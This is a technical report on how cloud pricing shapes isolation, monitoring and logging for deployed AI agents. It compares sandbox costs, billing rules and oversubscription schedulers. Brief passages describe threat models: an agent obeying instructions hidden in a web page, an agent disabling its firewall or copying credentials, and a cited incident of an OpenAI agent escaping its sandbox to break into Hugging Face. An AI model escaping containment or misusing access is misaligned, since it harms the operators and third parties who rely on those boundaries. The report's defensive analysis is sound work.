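# How Cloud Pricing and Infrastructure Economics Shape Safety Architecture for Deployed AI Agents

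## What a deployed agent runs on and how it is billed

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. If a customer complains about a late parcel, an agent can look up the order, open a claim with the courier and issue the refund, while a chatbot can only reply with text. The agent may also write a short program if the data need sorting. Companies generally rent the processors, memory and storage for this work from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, and they usually rent the model too.

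Companies also rent many of the protections around the agent. Isolation limits what the agent can reach, so a destructive command damages only one confined environment. Monitoring checks the agent's actions, sometimes before they go through and sometimes afterwards. Logging records what the agent did, so that someone can later investigate errors such as repeated refunds to one customer. These protections all sit outside the model, and none of them depends on the model behaving well. Each has its own pricing rule, and if those rules make one check nearly free and another expensive, that will affect which ones a company buys.

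### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs its support agent on AgentCore, AWS's set of services for AI agents, and a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The message opens a session, and AWS gives that session a dedicated microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, memory and files. This is the agent's sandbox, the confined environment in which its actions run. Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents also get one virtual machine per session, according to InfoQ (2026). The shop pays AWS by the second for processor time and memory.

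The harness is an ordinary program that runs inside the sandbox. It assembles text for the model, sends it off and acts on the reply. The model runs somewhere else. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes this split as the usual arrangement on agent platforms. The harness and the model can come from different companies. For example, AWS's *Overview* of AgentCore lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral among the suppliers whose models work with it.

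Models read and write tokens, fragments of text that average somewhat less than a word, and sellers charge for them by the million. Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's models, costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens on the price page for AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the service through which AWS resells models. The model keeps nothing between calls. So the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step, with the latest result on the end. If the first call carries S tokens and each step adds a more, then n steps send

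nS + a · n(n − 1)/2

input tokens in total, and the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, followed one production session to its 261st step, where the model had to process 166,721 tokens in order to write 151. Sellers soften this by keeping the work already done on repeated text and charging less for it.

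In the parcel case, the model's first reply is a tool call, a request to look up the order. The order database is outside the sandbox, so the call goes through a gateway, which passes requests between the agent and other systems. If the tool had been code, it could have run in the sandbox and added only processor time and memory to the bill. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, AWS's price list for these services, puts forwarding at $0.005 per thousand calls. The shop can also attach an authorisation check to the gateway, a fixed rule outside the model that allows or denies a tool call before it runs. For example, the rule might deny refunds above $200. AWS charges $0.000025 per check, which is five times its price for forwarding a call but still only $25 for a million checks.

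The database returns a result, the harness adds it to the conversation, and the loop repeats until the model writes to the customer instead of requesting another tool. Each step leaves a record called a span, and a session's spans together make up its trace. AWS charges for these records by the gigabyte. In its worked example, the rates are $0.35 for spans and $0.50 for the fuller text of the model's and tools' inputs and outputs. The shop may also pay for a model judge, a second language model that reads the trace and scores it for problems.

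| Part | Job in this request | Usual supplier | Unit charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action | Model developer, directly or through a cloud | Input and output tokens |
| Sandbox | Runs the harness and any generated code | Cloud provider or sandbox specialist | Processor-seconds, gigabyte-seconds |
| Gateway | Carries calls to outside systems | Cloud provider | Requests |
| Authorisation check | Allows or denies each call | Cloud provider or the shop's own code | Requests |
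| Outside system | Holds orders and tickets | The shop or a software vendor | Varies, often seats |
| Log | Keeps the trace | Cloud provider or monitoring vendor | Gigabytes |
| Model judge | Scores the trace | Cloud provider or a model the shop picks | Evaluation jobs plus tokens |

A seat is a fixed monthly price per human user, whatever the amount of use, and some security products also come on those terms.

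### Why the bill differs from a web server's

A web server typically answers a request in well under a second and then has nothing more to do for that visitor. One process can serve thousands of people, because it runs only code that its owner chose to install. AWS built its Lambda functions for this kind of work. *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, AWS's June 2026 announcement of microVMs that customers can rent directly, says that such functions do not suit long interactive sessions that have to keep their state.

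Agent sessions are exactly that. Chang and colleagues examined a day of production records from a coding agent, 35,037 sessions in all. The median session spent only 20% of its lifetime executing, and they counted the model's own working time as execution. The rest was waiting, for a person to approve a step or type the next instruction, or for another agent to finish. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes and some lasted overnight, and the sandbox stayed allocated throughout. (On AgentCore, AWS by default stops a session after 15 idle minutes, or after eight hours in any case.)

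Even when a program runs without human pauses, its sandbox spends much of the time waiting for the model. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares several frameworks for building agents, found that this wait takes up between about 47% and 78% of run time. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran open-source agents on public benchmarks and found the processor idle more than 80% of the time and the memory more than 50%. Their samples from over a hundred sandboxes on a commercial platform of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, showed similar spikes in use. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the production sandboxes at the AI company DeepSeek, where processor use comes in short bursts while memory and accumulated state persist between them.

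An idle agent's processor and memory affect the bill differently. The provider can reassign the processor to another customer almost at once, but the memory still holds the agent's half-finished work. The provider must either leave that work in memory or save it and restore it later, which has its own cost.

An agent may also run code that the model has just written after reading input from a customer or a web page, and that no one at the company has reviewed. Running this code in a process shared with other customers would be reckless, so each session gets its own isolated environment. This isolation makes a session's idle memory harder to share with other sessions.

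The sandbox's share of the total cost varies widely. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models at maximum effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Processor and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. The sandbox's share rises as tokens get cheaper, and token prices have fallen very quickly. *TideSand* reports that, among models scoring at least 50% on an earlier version of the benchmark, the cheapest released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 cost $0.111. Over the same period, the rates for Fargate, AWS's container rental service, did not change. AgentCore's processor rate has risen from the $0.0895 an hour that VentureBeat reported at the 2025 launch to $0.1276 for the current version on Arm chips.

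### The reference workload

To compare what protections cost on the same deployment, this report uses an example from AWS's AgentCore price list, a customer-support agent that handles one million sessions a month over chat and email. Each session lasts ten minutes and includes ten model steps, ten tool calls and one search of the shop's policy documents. The agent spends 90% of that time waiting for the model, another system or the customer, and uses one virtual processor for the remaining 60 seconds. It occupies 1 GB of memory for 300 seconds, 2 GB for 150 and 2.5 GB for 150, for a total of 975 gigabyte-seconds.

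- Processor: 60 seconds × $0.1276 ÷ 3,600 = $0.0021
- Memory: 975 gigabyte-seconds × $0.0169 ÷ 3,600 = $0.0046

The total is $0.0067 per session, or $6,703 a month, and memory accounts for about two-thirds of it. AgentCore uses active billing, which charges only for the processor time and memory used. The processor charge stops while the agent waits, but the memory charge continues until AWS reclaims the memory, which it does only after 120 seconds without use.

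The assumed 90% waiting time is higher than any figure in *AgentLens*, and higher than the 30–70% that AWS itself calls typical elsewhere on the same price list. But the support agent also waits for a person to type, which the *AgentLens* figures leave out. If the agent kept one processor fully busy whenever it was not waiting, the monthly bill would be about $9,300 with 78% waiting and about $15,800 with 47%.

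That last condition is doubtful. A better test is to compare processor use averaged over the session, since that is what the shop pays for. In the AWS example, the average works out to 10% of one processor. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports averages of 7.6% and 13.2% of one core for coding agents running on two different models. The AWS figure falls inside that range, though this is only a rough check because coding and customer support are different work.

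AWS has changed the example before. AWSInsider (2025) reported a version in which 10 million requests a month cost about $7,625, roughly a ninth of the present cost per request. The rise in rates since then is far too small to explain the difference, so the older version must have assumed much lighter sessions, and comparing the two totals does not show a price trend.

### What a protection adds to the bill

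The $6,703 covers the runtime alone. For the whole session the sum is

session cost = model tokens + sandbox + checks + logs + delay

Checks include authorisation checks and model judges. A judge's tokens belong under checks, and counting them again under model tokens would inflate the total. Gateway fees can also go here, since forwarding ten million tool calls a month costs only $50. Delay doesn't appear on any invoice, but a two-second check keeps the customer waiting for two seconds and occupies the sandbox's memory while it runs.

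AWS gives no token counts for its support agent, so the first term has to rest on assumed ones: 3,000 tokens in the opening call, 500 more with each step, and 200 output tokens per step. By the formula above, ten steps send 52,500 input tokens and produce 2,000 output tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5's list price, with no discount for repeated text, that is about $0.19 a session or $187,500 a month, about 28 times the runtime bill. At the $0.111 per million tokens that Li and colleagues found for the cheapest July 2026 model, the same tokens would cost about $6,000 a month, slightly less than the runtime. A protection that doubled the sandbox bill would therefore raise the combined cost of tokens and sandbox by about 3% with Sonnet 5 and by about half with the cheapest model.

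An agent's harness uses processor time and memory even on a machine without isolation, so the cost of a protection is the difference between the bill with it and the bill without it. If a session costs $0.0067 with isolation and could have run on a shared machine for $0.005, isolation adds $0.0017.

The cost of authorisation checks is easy to calculate. A company that runs one check on each of its ten million monthly tool calls would save $250 a month by switching them off. Logs take some judgement, because most companies would keep a few records for fixing bugs anyway, and only the extra records count as a cost of safety. Isolation is harder to price because AWS does not sell the metered AgentCore runtime without the microVM, so its price list has no figure to subtract. The closest alternative on the list is to rent whole machines by the hour, with a management fee of 12% on most types,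 and run several agents on each. Whether this is cheaper depends on how many agents fit on a machine and how busy they keep it.

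## What it costs to give each agent its own sandbox

Sandboxes differ in what an attacker has to break to get out, and much of the difference involves the kernel, the central program of an operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and network connections, and other programs reach it through a few hundred system calls. A bug in the code behind any of these calls may let a program take over the kernel and the rest of the machine. The attacker can be the agent itself. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) assumes a hostile agent with full privileges inside the sandbox, whether it has obeyed instructions hidden in a web page or made a dangerous mistake of its own.

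### Boundaries on a shared kernel

The lightest boundary is a set of operating-system restrictions on one process. Linux can limit which files a process opens, which network ports it uses and which system calls it makes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines these features into a sandbox for coding agents and adds a supervising program for decisions that depend on what the agent is doing at the time, such as which address it is trying to reach. An attacker gets out through either a rule the owner made too permissive or a kernel bug.

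On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a trivial command. Redis, an in-memory database, ran as fast inside it as outside, to within measurement noise. A network round trip takes 55 microseconds instead of 20 when it goes through the supervisor, but a call to a model takes thousands of times longer than that. Sandlock also passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, for example by blocking an attempt to read a file outside the permitted folders. These checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they don't include attempts to exploit the kernel, which Wang and Zheng leave out of scope. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM where hostile customers share a machine.

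A container also shares the host's kernel, but it gives a group of processes a private view of the file system and network, with limits on processor time and memory. *Aquifer* (2026) notes that one kernel vulnerability can still compromise every customer on the server, so the attacker's task hardly changes. A container can also expose the host if it is carelessly given access to the host's folders or to the program that manages containers (Nagashima, *Coding Agents in KVM*, 2026).

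Containers add little overhead. *Nexus* (2026) compared the same program with and without Docker, the best-known container software, and found that Docker added between 0.026 and 1.187 ms per request, with no clear difference in memory use. Wang and Zheng found that Redis in Docker reached only about 76% of its normal throughput. Because 50 clients were sending requests at once, that drop works out to about 0.2 ms more per request, which is within the range in *Nexus*.

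Docker is slower to start, taking roughly a quarter of a second to run the trivial command, about 44 times as long as Sandlock. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that an agent container uses about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at peak, so 512 of them took up only 5% of the memory on a 2 TB machine.

### Sandboxes with their own kernel

gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls itself, which *ParaCell* (2026) credits with reducing the part of the host kernel open to attack. An attacker has to take over the Sentry and then find a hole in what the Sentry can still reach. The host's kernel is still underneath, though, and *Nanvix* (2026) groups gVisor with containers for that reason.

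A microVM has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware separates it from the host. To reach the host, an attacker with full control inside the microVM must break the virtual machine monitor, the small host program that runs the microVM, or the virtualisation code beneath it. The usual products are Firecracker, which AWS uses for Lambda, and Kata Containers. Wu and colleagues explain that agent platforms choose microVMs because one host serves many companies and a container is too weak a boundary between them.

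*Nanvix* reports start-up times for the same tiny web server under several isolation boundaries on one machine. Each time runs from the first request to the first response, including network setup.

| Boundary | Median start-up | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary process) | 3 ms | 19 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms |
| Firecracker, booted from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms |

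A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already booted. Providers rely on snapshots because, as *Aquifer* explains, each new microVM needs its own virtual processor, network card and disk, and cannot simply branch off from a running one as a process can. Once the server was running, a request took 121 microseconds in an ordinary process, 240 in a Firecracker microVM and 387 in gVisor. The microVM has a stronger boundary than gVisor, yet it handled requests faster and, if a snapshot was ready, started sooner.

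For a ten-minute support session, these differences hardly matter. A one-second boot takes up less than 0.2% of the session, and AWS starts charging only when the microVM is ready. Start-up time matters more if a company opens a new sandbox for every tool call, since ten cold boots would add more than ten seconds to the session. The slowdown from gVisor is also small compared with the model's delay. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, which added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20–40%. Each call to the model took 500 to 3,000 ms.

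MicroVMs cost more in memory. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) tested a program that kept requesting memory while up to seven neighbours did the same. Performance dropped in containers and gVisor, which compete for the host kernel's memory allocator. It held steady in Firecracker microVMs because they obtain memory from the host early and then reuse it internally. But the host doesn't get that memory back when the agent has finished with it, and Wu and colleagues identify memory held for the life of the task as the drawback of the isolation. gVisor can report freed memory directly to the host.

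Snapshots reduce the memory overhead. When *Nanvix* replayed production traffic at the same request rate, Firecracker's memory use peaked at 2,211 MiB when it booted from scratch and 382 MiB when it started from snapshots. Some overhead remains, and AgentCore customers pay for it because AgentCore bills for the system's memory use as well as the agent's, with a minimum of 128 MB.

### Memory encrypted against the host

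The boundaries above protect the host and its other customers from the agent. A confidential virtual machine also protects the agent's data from the host. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host's software cannot access, so a rogue administrator at the cloud provider would find only scrambled data. An attacker could still read the data by defeating the processor's protection or getting into the virtual machine some other way. The encryption also does not stop an agent from sending a customer's records to the wrong person through a tool call.

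In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Niroula, Shan and Ding (2026) found that four confidential machines running an image-recognition program used about 10 GB of memory, compared with 4 GB for four ordinary ones. The largest gaps across their programs were 120–147%. Most of the difference arises because an ordinary host can keep a single copy of memory pages that several machines have in common, but cannot identify matching pages once each machine encrypts them with a different key. With page sharing switched off, the ordinary machines needed about 9.2 GB. A provider that already refuses to share pages between customers would therefore see a much smaller increase, roughly 9% to 18% across the three programs tested.

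Niroula and colleagues also cite earlier measurements in which confidential machines took up to 231% longer to boot on AMD chips and up to 394% longer on Intel chips. After boot, the slowdown depends on the work. Several programs heavy on calculation or disk access lost less than 10% of their performance, while image recognition went from 201 to 348 ms. Image recognition slowed because its threads kept going idle and waking up, and each change passes control to the host and back. With the processor kept awake, the times were 30.8 ms on the ordinary machine and 31.8 ms on the confidential one. An agent also waits a lot, but for seconds at a time, so it should cause far fewer of these handovers. This is an inference, since none of the test programs was an agent.

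Other results fit this pattern. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) found an average slowdown of 0.77% for a calculation-heavy program on AMD chips and cites larger slowdowns for programs that do a lot of input and output. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), confidential containers took 27% to 32% longer than ordinary ones on HackBench, a benchmark in which many processes pass messages to each other.

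### The same session under two billing rules

Customers never see most of this overhead as a separate charge. The reference session costs $0.0067 under AWS's active billing. E2B and Daytona, which specialise in sandboxes, use wall-clock billing instead. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* gives rates of $0.0504 per virtual processor (vCPU) per hour and $0.0162 per GiB of memory per hour. Customers pay these rates on all the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Daytona lists the same rates.

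The support agent needs one processor and, at its peak, 2.5 GB of memory. Treating GB and GiB as equal, the shop would pay:

- Processor: 1 vCPU × 600 seconds × $0.0504 ÷ 3,600 = $0.0084
- Memory: 2.5 GiB × 600 seconds × $0.0162 ÷ 3,600 = $0.0068

That comes to $0.0152 a session, or about $15,150 a month, which is 2.3 times the AWS price. The shop pays for a processor that is idle for nine minutes out of ten. It also pays for 2.5 GiB of memory for the whole session, although the agent needs that much only for the last two and a half minutes. If the shop kept E2B's default of two processors, the price would rise to $0.0236 a session.

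AWS charges far more for each hour of processor time, so its advantage disappears when the agent is busy enough. If b is the share of the session in which the agent keeps one processor fully busy, and its memory use stays the same, the two prices are equal when

0.0213b + 0.0046 = 0.0152

which gives b ≈ 0.50. On processor charges alone the break-even would come at 39%, the ratio of the two hourly rates, and AWS's lower memory charge moves it up to about half. It falls back to 38% if the agent holds all 2.5 GB from start to finish, and to 39% on AWS's more expensive x86 chips. The coding agents in *AgentCgroup* were far below any of these. A sandbox that spends most of its time compiling software or processing data could easily be above them, and would cost less under wall-clock billing.

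AWS rents out a plain machine with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory, the c7g.2xlarge, for $0.289 an hour. The same capacity costs $0.66 an hour at E2B's rates and $1.29 at AWS's microVM rates if the agents use all of it. With microVMs, AWS can charge nothing for idle processors because its rate for processors in use is so high.

Customers can reduce the cost of wall-clock billing by pausing sandboxes. E2B stops charging when a sandbox pauses and can pause idle ones automatically. To match AWS's $0.0067, the shop would have to keep each sandbox paused for about 335 of its 600 seconds. In *DeltaBox* (2026), saving the state of a self-hosted E2B sandbox took 1.07 seconds and restoring it took 0.42. Pausing is therefore reasonable when a customer takes a minute to reply, but makes little sense during a two-second call to the model. Restoring the sandbox also delays the agent's next action.

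Fixed fees matter less at this volume. A million ten-minute sessions a month means an average of about 231 running at once. That is more than the 100 sandboxes for which E2B's price calculator shows no concurrency charge on the $150-a-month Pro plan, so the shop would probably need a larger plan. The Enterprise plan has a $3,000 monthly minimum, which the shop's usage would exceed anyway.

A provider's billing rule doesn't follow from how strongly it isolates its sandboxes. *Sandbox Pricing Calculator*, an unofficial comparison site, lists Modal as charging for active processor time and Freestyle as charging for wall-clock time. Prasakis classes E2B's sandboxes as microVMs and Daytona's as a mixture of shared-kernel and microVM designs, but the two charge the same rates. For this workload, the billing rule changes the price more than any measured microVM overhead does.

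### Several agents on one machine

The price of AgentCore's shared option, which runs several agents on one rented machine, is the closest thing to a price without isolation. A c7g.2xlarge costs $0.3237 an hour including AWS's 12% fee, or $0.0539 for ten minutes. If n sessions run at once, each costs $0.0539 ÷ n for ten minutes.

Memory limits how many sessions can run in 16 GB. The average session uses 1.625 GB, so nine need about 14.6 GB on average and seem to fit. Six fit even if they all reach their 2.5 GB peak at the same time.

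| Arrangement | Cost per session | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Own microVM, Arm chips, committed rate | $0.0052 | $5,237 |
| Shared machine, nine at a time | $0.0060 | $5,994 |
| Own microVM, Arm chips | $0.0067 | $6,703 |
| Own microVM, x86 chips | $0.0079 | $7,898 |
| Shared machine, six at a time | $0.0090 | $8,991 |
| Own sandbox, wall-clock billing | $0.0152 | $15,150 |

A separate microVM at the standard Arm rate costs $0.0007 more per session than running nine sessions on one machine, or about $700 a month. It costs $0.0023 less per session than running six on one machine, which saves nearly $2,300 a month. The break-even point is almost exactly eight sessions per machine.

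Eight sessions per machine is hard to sustain. If sessions start at random times, nine together need more than 16 GB about 20% of the time, eight about 4% and seven about 0.2%, even with no memory set aside for the operating system. When memory runs out, sessions slow down or fail. The shop also has to keep the machine that full at night, when fewer customers write in, or shut machines down as traffic falls. Larger machines even out the peaks. One with eight times the memory at eight times the price could run 70 sessions at $0.0062 each and would run short of memory only about 0.4% of the time. Going further requires oversubscription, which means promising the agents more than the machine has. Li and colleagues designed *TideSand* for this.

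Customers who commit to long-term use of machines get a discount, which can also change the result, although AWS still calculates its fee on the full price. With a discount of about 29%, running six sessions per machine would match the standard microVM price. But AWS also offers a lower committed rate for microVMs, and matching that would take a machine discount of about 47%.

Sharing a machine is cheaper when sessions are much lighter. Suppose the support agent used the same processor time but a constant 200 MB of memory, the peak for the agent containers above. Forty sessions would then use half the machine's memory and, on average, half its processors, at a cost of $0.0013 per session. Isolating each session in its own microVM would double the cost to $0.0027, though the difference would still be only about $1,300 a month.

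The shop gives up protection between its own customers when they share a machine. The rented machine is still separate from other AWS customers' machines, but an attacker who broke out of one container through a kernel bug could reach the conversations of up to eight of the shop's other customers.

A compromise is to isolate only the riskiest step, which is running the programs that the model writes. Those programs go to a separate sandbox, while the harness, which is the company's own code, can run on a shared machine. AWS sells such a sandbox, called Code Interpreter. In AWS's worked example, a two-minute run with 48 seconds of activity on two processors and 4 GB of memory costs $0.0036. If one support session in twenty needed such a run, the shop would pay about $180 a month. However, the harness, which reads customers' messages and holds the conversation, would remain on the shared machine.

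### Running the machines without a sandbox provider

A company can also set up its own sandboxes, using open-source software such as Firecracker or gVisor on machines it rents or owns. This removes the provider's margin, but someone has to update the host's kernel and the virtualisation software, rebuild the images that sandboxes start from, and watch for machines running out of memory. Nagashima also points out that an agent with full control of its virtual machine can switch off any firewall inside it, so the operator must set up and maintain network limits outside the virtual machine.

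None of these sources gives a cost for staff, so we assume an engineer costs the shop $15,000 a month in total. At seven sessions per machine, the rent without AWS's management fee is about $6,900 a month, slightly more than the $6,703 for AWS's microVMs even before the shop pays anyone to look after the machines. Avoiding the fee saves about $830 a month, enough to pay for roughly nine hours of the engineer's time.

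Self-hosting looks better when compared with wall-clock billing. The shop would save about $8,300 a month over E2B's list price, a little over half the cost of an engineer. At ten times the traffic it would save about $83,000 a month, and the staff needed would probably grow much more slowly than the number of machines. But sellers also negotiate at that size, and both E2B and Daytona advertise custom pricing or volume discounts. As a middle option, E2B's Enterprise plan runs its software inside the customer's own cloud account.

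A small group with spare hardware, by contrast, pays almost nothing for capacity, so the hours spent on maintenance are nearly the whole cost. Nagashima's KVM-Agent, which automates most of the work of giving a coding agent its own virtual machine, was developed in parallel across three virtual machines on older laboratory computers.

### When a cheaper boundary is enough

The strongest reason to use a microVM is that strangers share the machine, which doesn't apply to a developer running a coding agent on a personal laptop. The main dangers there are that the agent deletes files, reads passwords or sends private data elsewhere. Operating-system restrictions can block much of this while adding about 5 ms per command.

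Convenience also matters, because a light sandbox that developers leave on will protect them better than a microVM they find too awkward to install. Wang and Zheng describe coding agents that start dozens of short programs a minute. At 24 a minute, starting a fresh Docker container for each would take about six seconds of every minute, while Sandlock would take about a seventh of a second. Keeping one container open for the whole session avoids most of that delay. Even so, in a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community and university forums, and treats the answers as an informal signal.

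The argument gets weaker as agents get better at finding vulnerabilities. Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of flaws, escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an agent can find and exploit kernel bugs by itself, a design that treats them as out of scope ignores a realistic attack. A laptop may also hold an employer's code or customers' records, so the agent may be handling more than its owner's data. The online shop clearly fails the test because, although it owns the agent, every session contains a different person's orders and address.

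Operators can put a lightweight boundary inside a strong one. DeepSeek trains its agents in containers that run inside larger virtual machines, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). This can save a lot of memory. Niroula and colleagues found that four copies of a minimal program took 4.3 GB in four ordinary virtual machines without page sharing, but 1.1 GB in a single one. Those were full-sized virtual machines, so the saving with microVMs would be smaller. A shop could give each customer a microVM and run that customer's sessions in containers inside it.

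None of these boundaries protects the credentials a company gives the agent. An agent in a virtual machine still needs a token (a digital key) to open the order database or a code repository, and an attacker who controls the machine can copy it. Nagashima advises issuing tokens that cover a single project and expire soon. Deleting the machine does not cancel a stolen token, so the owner also has to revoke it with the service that issued it.

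## How providers fit more agents on a machine

Under active billing, a provider earns little from a sandbox that is waiting. At AgentCore's Arm rates, a sandbox holding 1 GB of memory brings in about 1.7 cents an hour while its processor is idle and about 14.5 cents while it is busy. The sandbox occupies the memory either way, so the provider makes money by putting enough sandboxes on each machine that some are always working.

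The reference workload shows why providers have an incentive to fit more sessions on each machine. An 8-processor, 16 GB machine fits six sessions if each is allotted its peak memory. Those six would bring in about $0.24 an hour, less than the $0.289 AWS charges for the plain machine. Nine sessions at average memory would bring in $0.36 but still keep less than one of the eight processors busy, so selling the remaining processor capacity requires oversubscription.

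Providers that bill by wall-clock time also gain from oversubscription, because they can charge two customers for the same processor. They depend on it less, though, since six fully reserved sessions would earn $0.55 an hour at E2B's rates. Li and colleagues describe oversubscription at two sandbox companies. E2B assigns physical memory only when a sandbox first uses it, and Modal guarantees each sandbox a minimum of processor time and lets it use more when some is free.

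Li and colleagues explain the principle with two agents that each need a processor every other second and wait for the model in between. If each agent has its own processor, both processors are idle half the time. If the agents share one processor by taking turns, the provider needs half as much hardware. But if both start work in the same second, each gets half the processor and the work takes twice as long.

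Larger machines average out many of these clashes, but only up to a point. Suppose each agent needs one processor for a random 10% of the time. On a machine with eight processors, forty agents would need more than eight about 1.6% of the time, and sixty agents would need more than eight about 14% of the time.

### Scheduling around the clashes

Li and colleagues built TideSand to oversubscribe a machine without slowing the agents' tools. It relies on an agent being unable to tell a delayed reply from a slow model. A proxy carries all traffic between the agent and the model. When a reply contains a demanding tool call, the proxy holds the reply until the machine has room. It passes on simple file reads and edits immediately.

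TideSand estimates the processor time a sandbox's call will need from the highest peak in that sandbox's last three demanding calls. If the estimate is at least half the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit. It releases the reply once expected total use is at most 70% of the machine's processor capacity and 80% of its memory bandwidth.

When memory use passes 90%, TideSand moves most of the memory of some waiting sandboxes to disk. It reads the data back when the model's reply arrives, before the tool starts.

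Some calls still use more than expected, so TideSand saves a copy of the sandbox before calls that could overload the machine. If use stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, TideSand stops the calls that have most exceeded their reservations, restores their sandboxes from the saved copies and runs the calls again later. In the tests, TideSand saved copies for fewer than 3% of calls and undid fewer than 0.5%.

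Undoing a call restores the sandbox's processes and files, but it cannot reverse changes the call has already made elsewhere. A script that had issued half a batch of refunds could issue them again when it is rerun. A single refund request uses too little processor time to be undone and rerun, but an operator would need to exempt heavier jobs that change outside systems.

Li and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs on a 64-core AWS machine, with two models and three benchmarks. They compared TideSand with strict reservation, which sets aside each sandbox's full allocation for its whole life. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour, and a similar share of calls ran at normal speed, meaning they took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs without competition. Compared with simpler oversubscription at similar throughput, TideSand raised the share of calls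 that ran at normal speed by between 7% and 44%.

Strict reservation is an easy baseline to beat on some of these tasks. Each sandbox for AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up numerical programs, reserves 8 processors and 16 GB of memory, so only seven fit in the part of the machine set aside for them. The support agent would gain less from better scheduling alone, because memory is its limiting resource and its average memory use is already 65% of its peak.

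For some agents, competition for the processor also produces wrong answers. An AlgoTune agent times several versions of a program and keeps the fastest, so heavy processor use by another agent during one test can lead it to reject the faster version. Li and colleagues measured the distortion by scoring the same finished programs under different policies. Compared with strict reservation, simple oversubscription raised the scores by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278% across 32 tasks. With TideSand, the average change was −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%. A second run under strict reservation differed from the first by 1%. A support agent doesn't time programs, so competition would only slow it down, although the shop would pay for the extra seconds under wall-clock billing.

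### Taking memory back

*AgentCgroup* finds that memory is the limit for coding agents too. Each agent's memory use peaks at 2 to 4 GB, so a machine with 128 GB can hold only 32 to 64 agents if it reserves peak memory for each, and its processors stay less than 36% busy. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. Such peaks last a second or two, so reserving memory for them wastes most of it.

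A host cannot easily recover idle memory from a microVM because it has no information about what the memory is for. The harness's memory and the leftovers of a finished tool both look unused, but the agent will need only the harness's memory again, and soon. The two also tend to be mixed in the same 2 MB blocks, so removing the leftovers without disturbing the harness takes extra work.

Wu and colleagues designed Tide, which gives the harness and each tool their own blocks of memory. It moves the harness's memory to disk during long waits for the model and discards a tool's memory when the tool exits. On six command-line tasks, Tide cut memory use by 34% to 45% across three harnesses, compared with microVMs that already reported their free memory to the host. The harnesses took 1% to 5% longer.

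A saving of that size would let a machine run 13 to 16 sessions of the reference workload instead of nine. The real gain would be smaller, since Wu and colleagues left out the memory each microVM held at the start and ran each task only once per harness. Who benefits depends on the billing rule. AgentCore stops charging for memory once AWS reclaims it, so reclaiming it earlier would reduce the shop's bill, while a customer billed for wall-clock time would pay the same.

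DeepSeek packs its own sandboxes densely. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* reports that about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, and that one machine has run 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers. The machines average about 1.6 TB of memory, or roughly 2 GB for each of 800 microVMs. In tests, sharing one copy of read-only system files among all the microVMs cut peak memory use by 40%, and reclaiming memory from file data they had stopped using cut average memory use by 21%.

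The same approach works on a small scale. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 252 sandboxes at once on the spare capacity of a single training machine. AgentZip (Li and colleagues) compresses the memory of waiting sandboxes by looking for content that matches a template or another sandbox. It restores memory pages shortly before the agent needs them.

If memory runs out anyway, the kernel normally kills a process, and an agent killed this way loses its accumulated work. *AgentCgroup* proposes a control that slows the less important agents instead. It replayed the memory use of three agents with a combined demand of about 1,233 MB on a machine limited to 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one of them without the control, but all three finished with it, and the priority agent took 2.8% longer. Slowing agents also distorts their timings. When Li and colleagues tested a version of this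 control, only 52% to 84% of tool calls ran at normal speed.

### What neighbours can learn from each other

Packing more customers onto a machine gives each of them more chances to observe the others through side channels. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns about a neighbour from timing or similar traces without reading its memory.

Sharing identical memory creates one such channel. *SnapShare* (Kondrashov, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works for the snapshots that providers use to start microVMs. An attacker puts a guess at a victim's data in its own snapshot and times how long it takes to load. A fast load suggests that the machine already held a matching copy, so the guess was right. To prevent this, AWS Lambda shares no snapshot data between customers. Encrypting the stored data would not help, because the attacker needs only the loading time.

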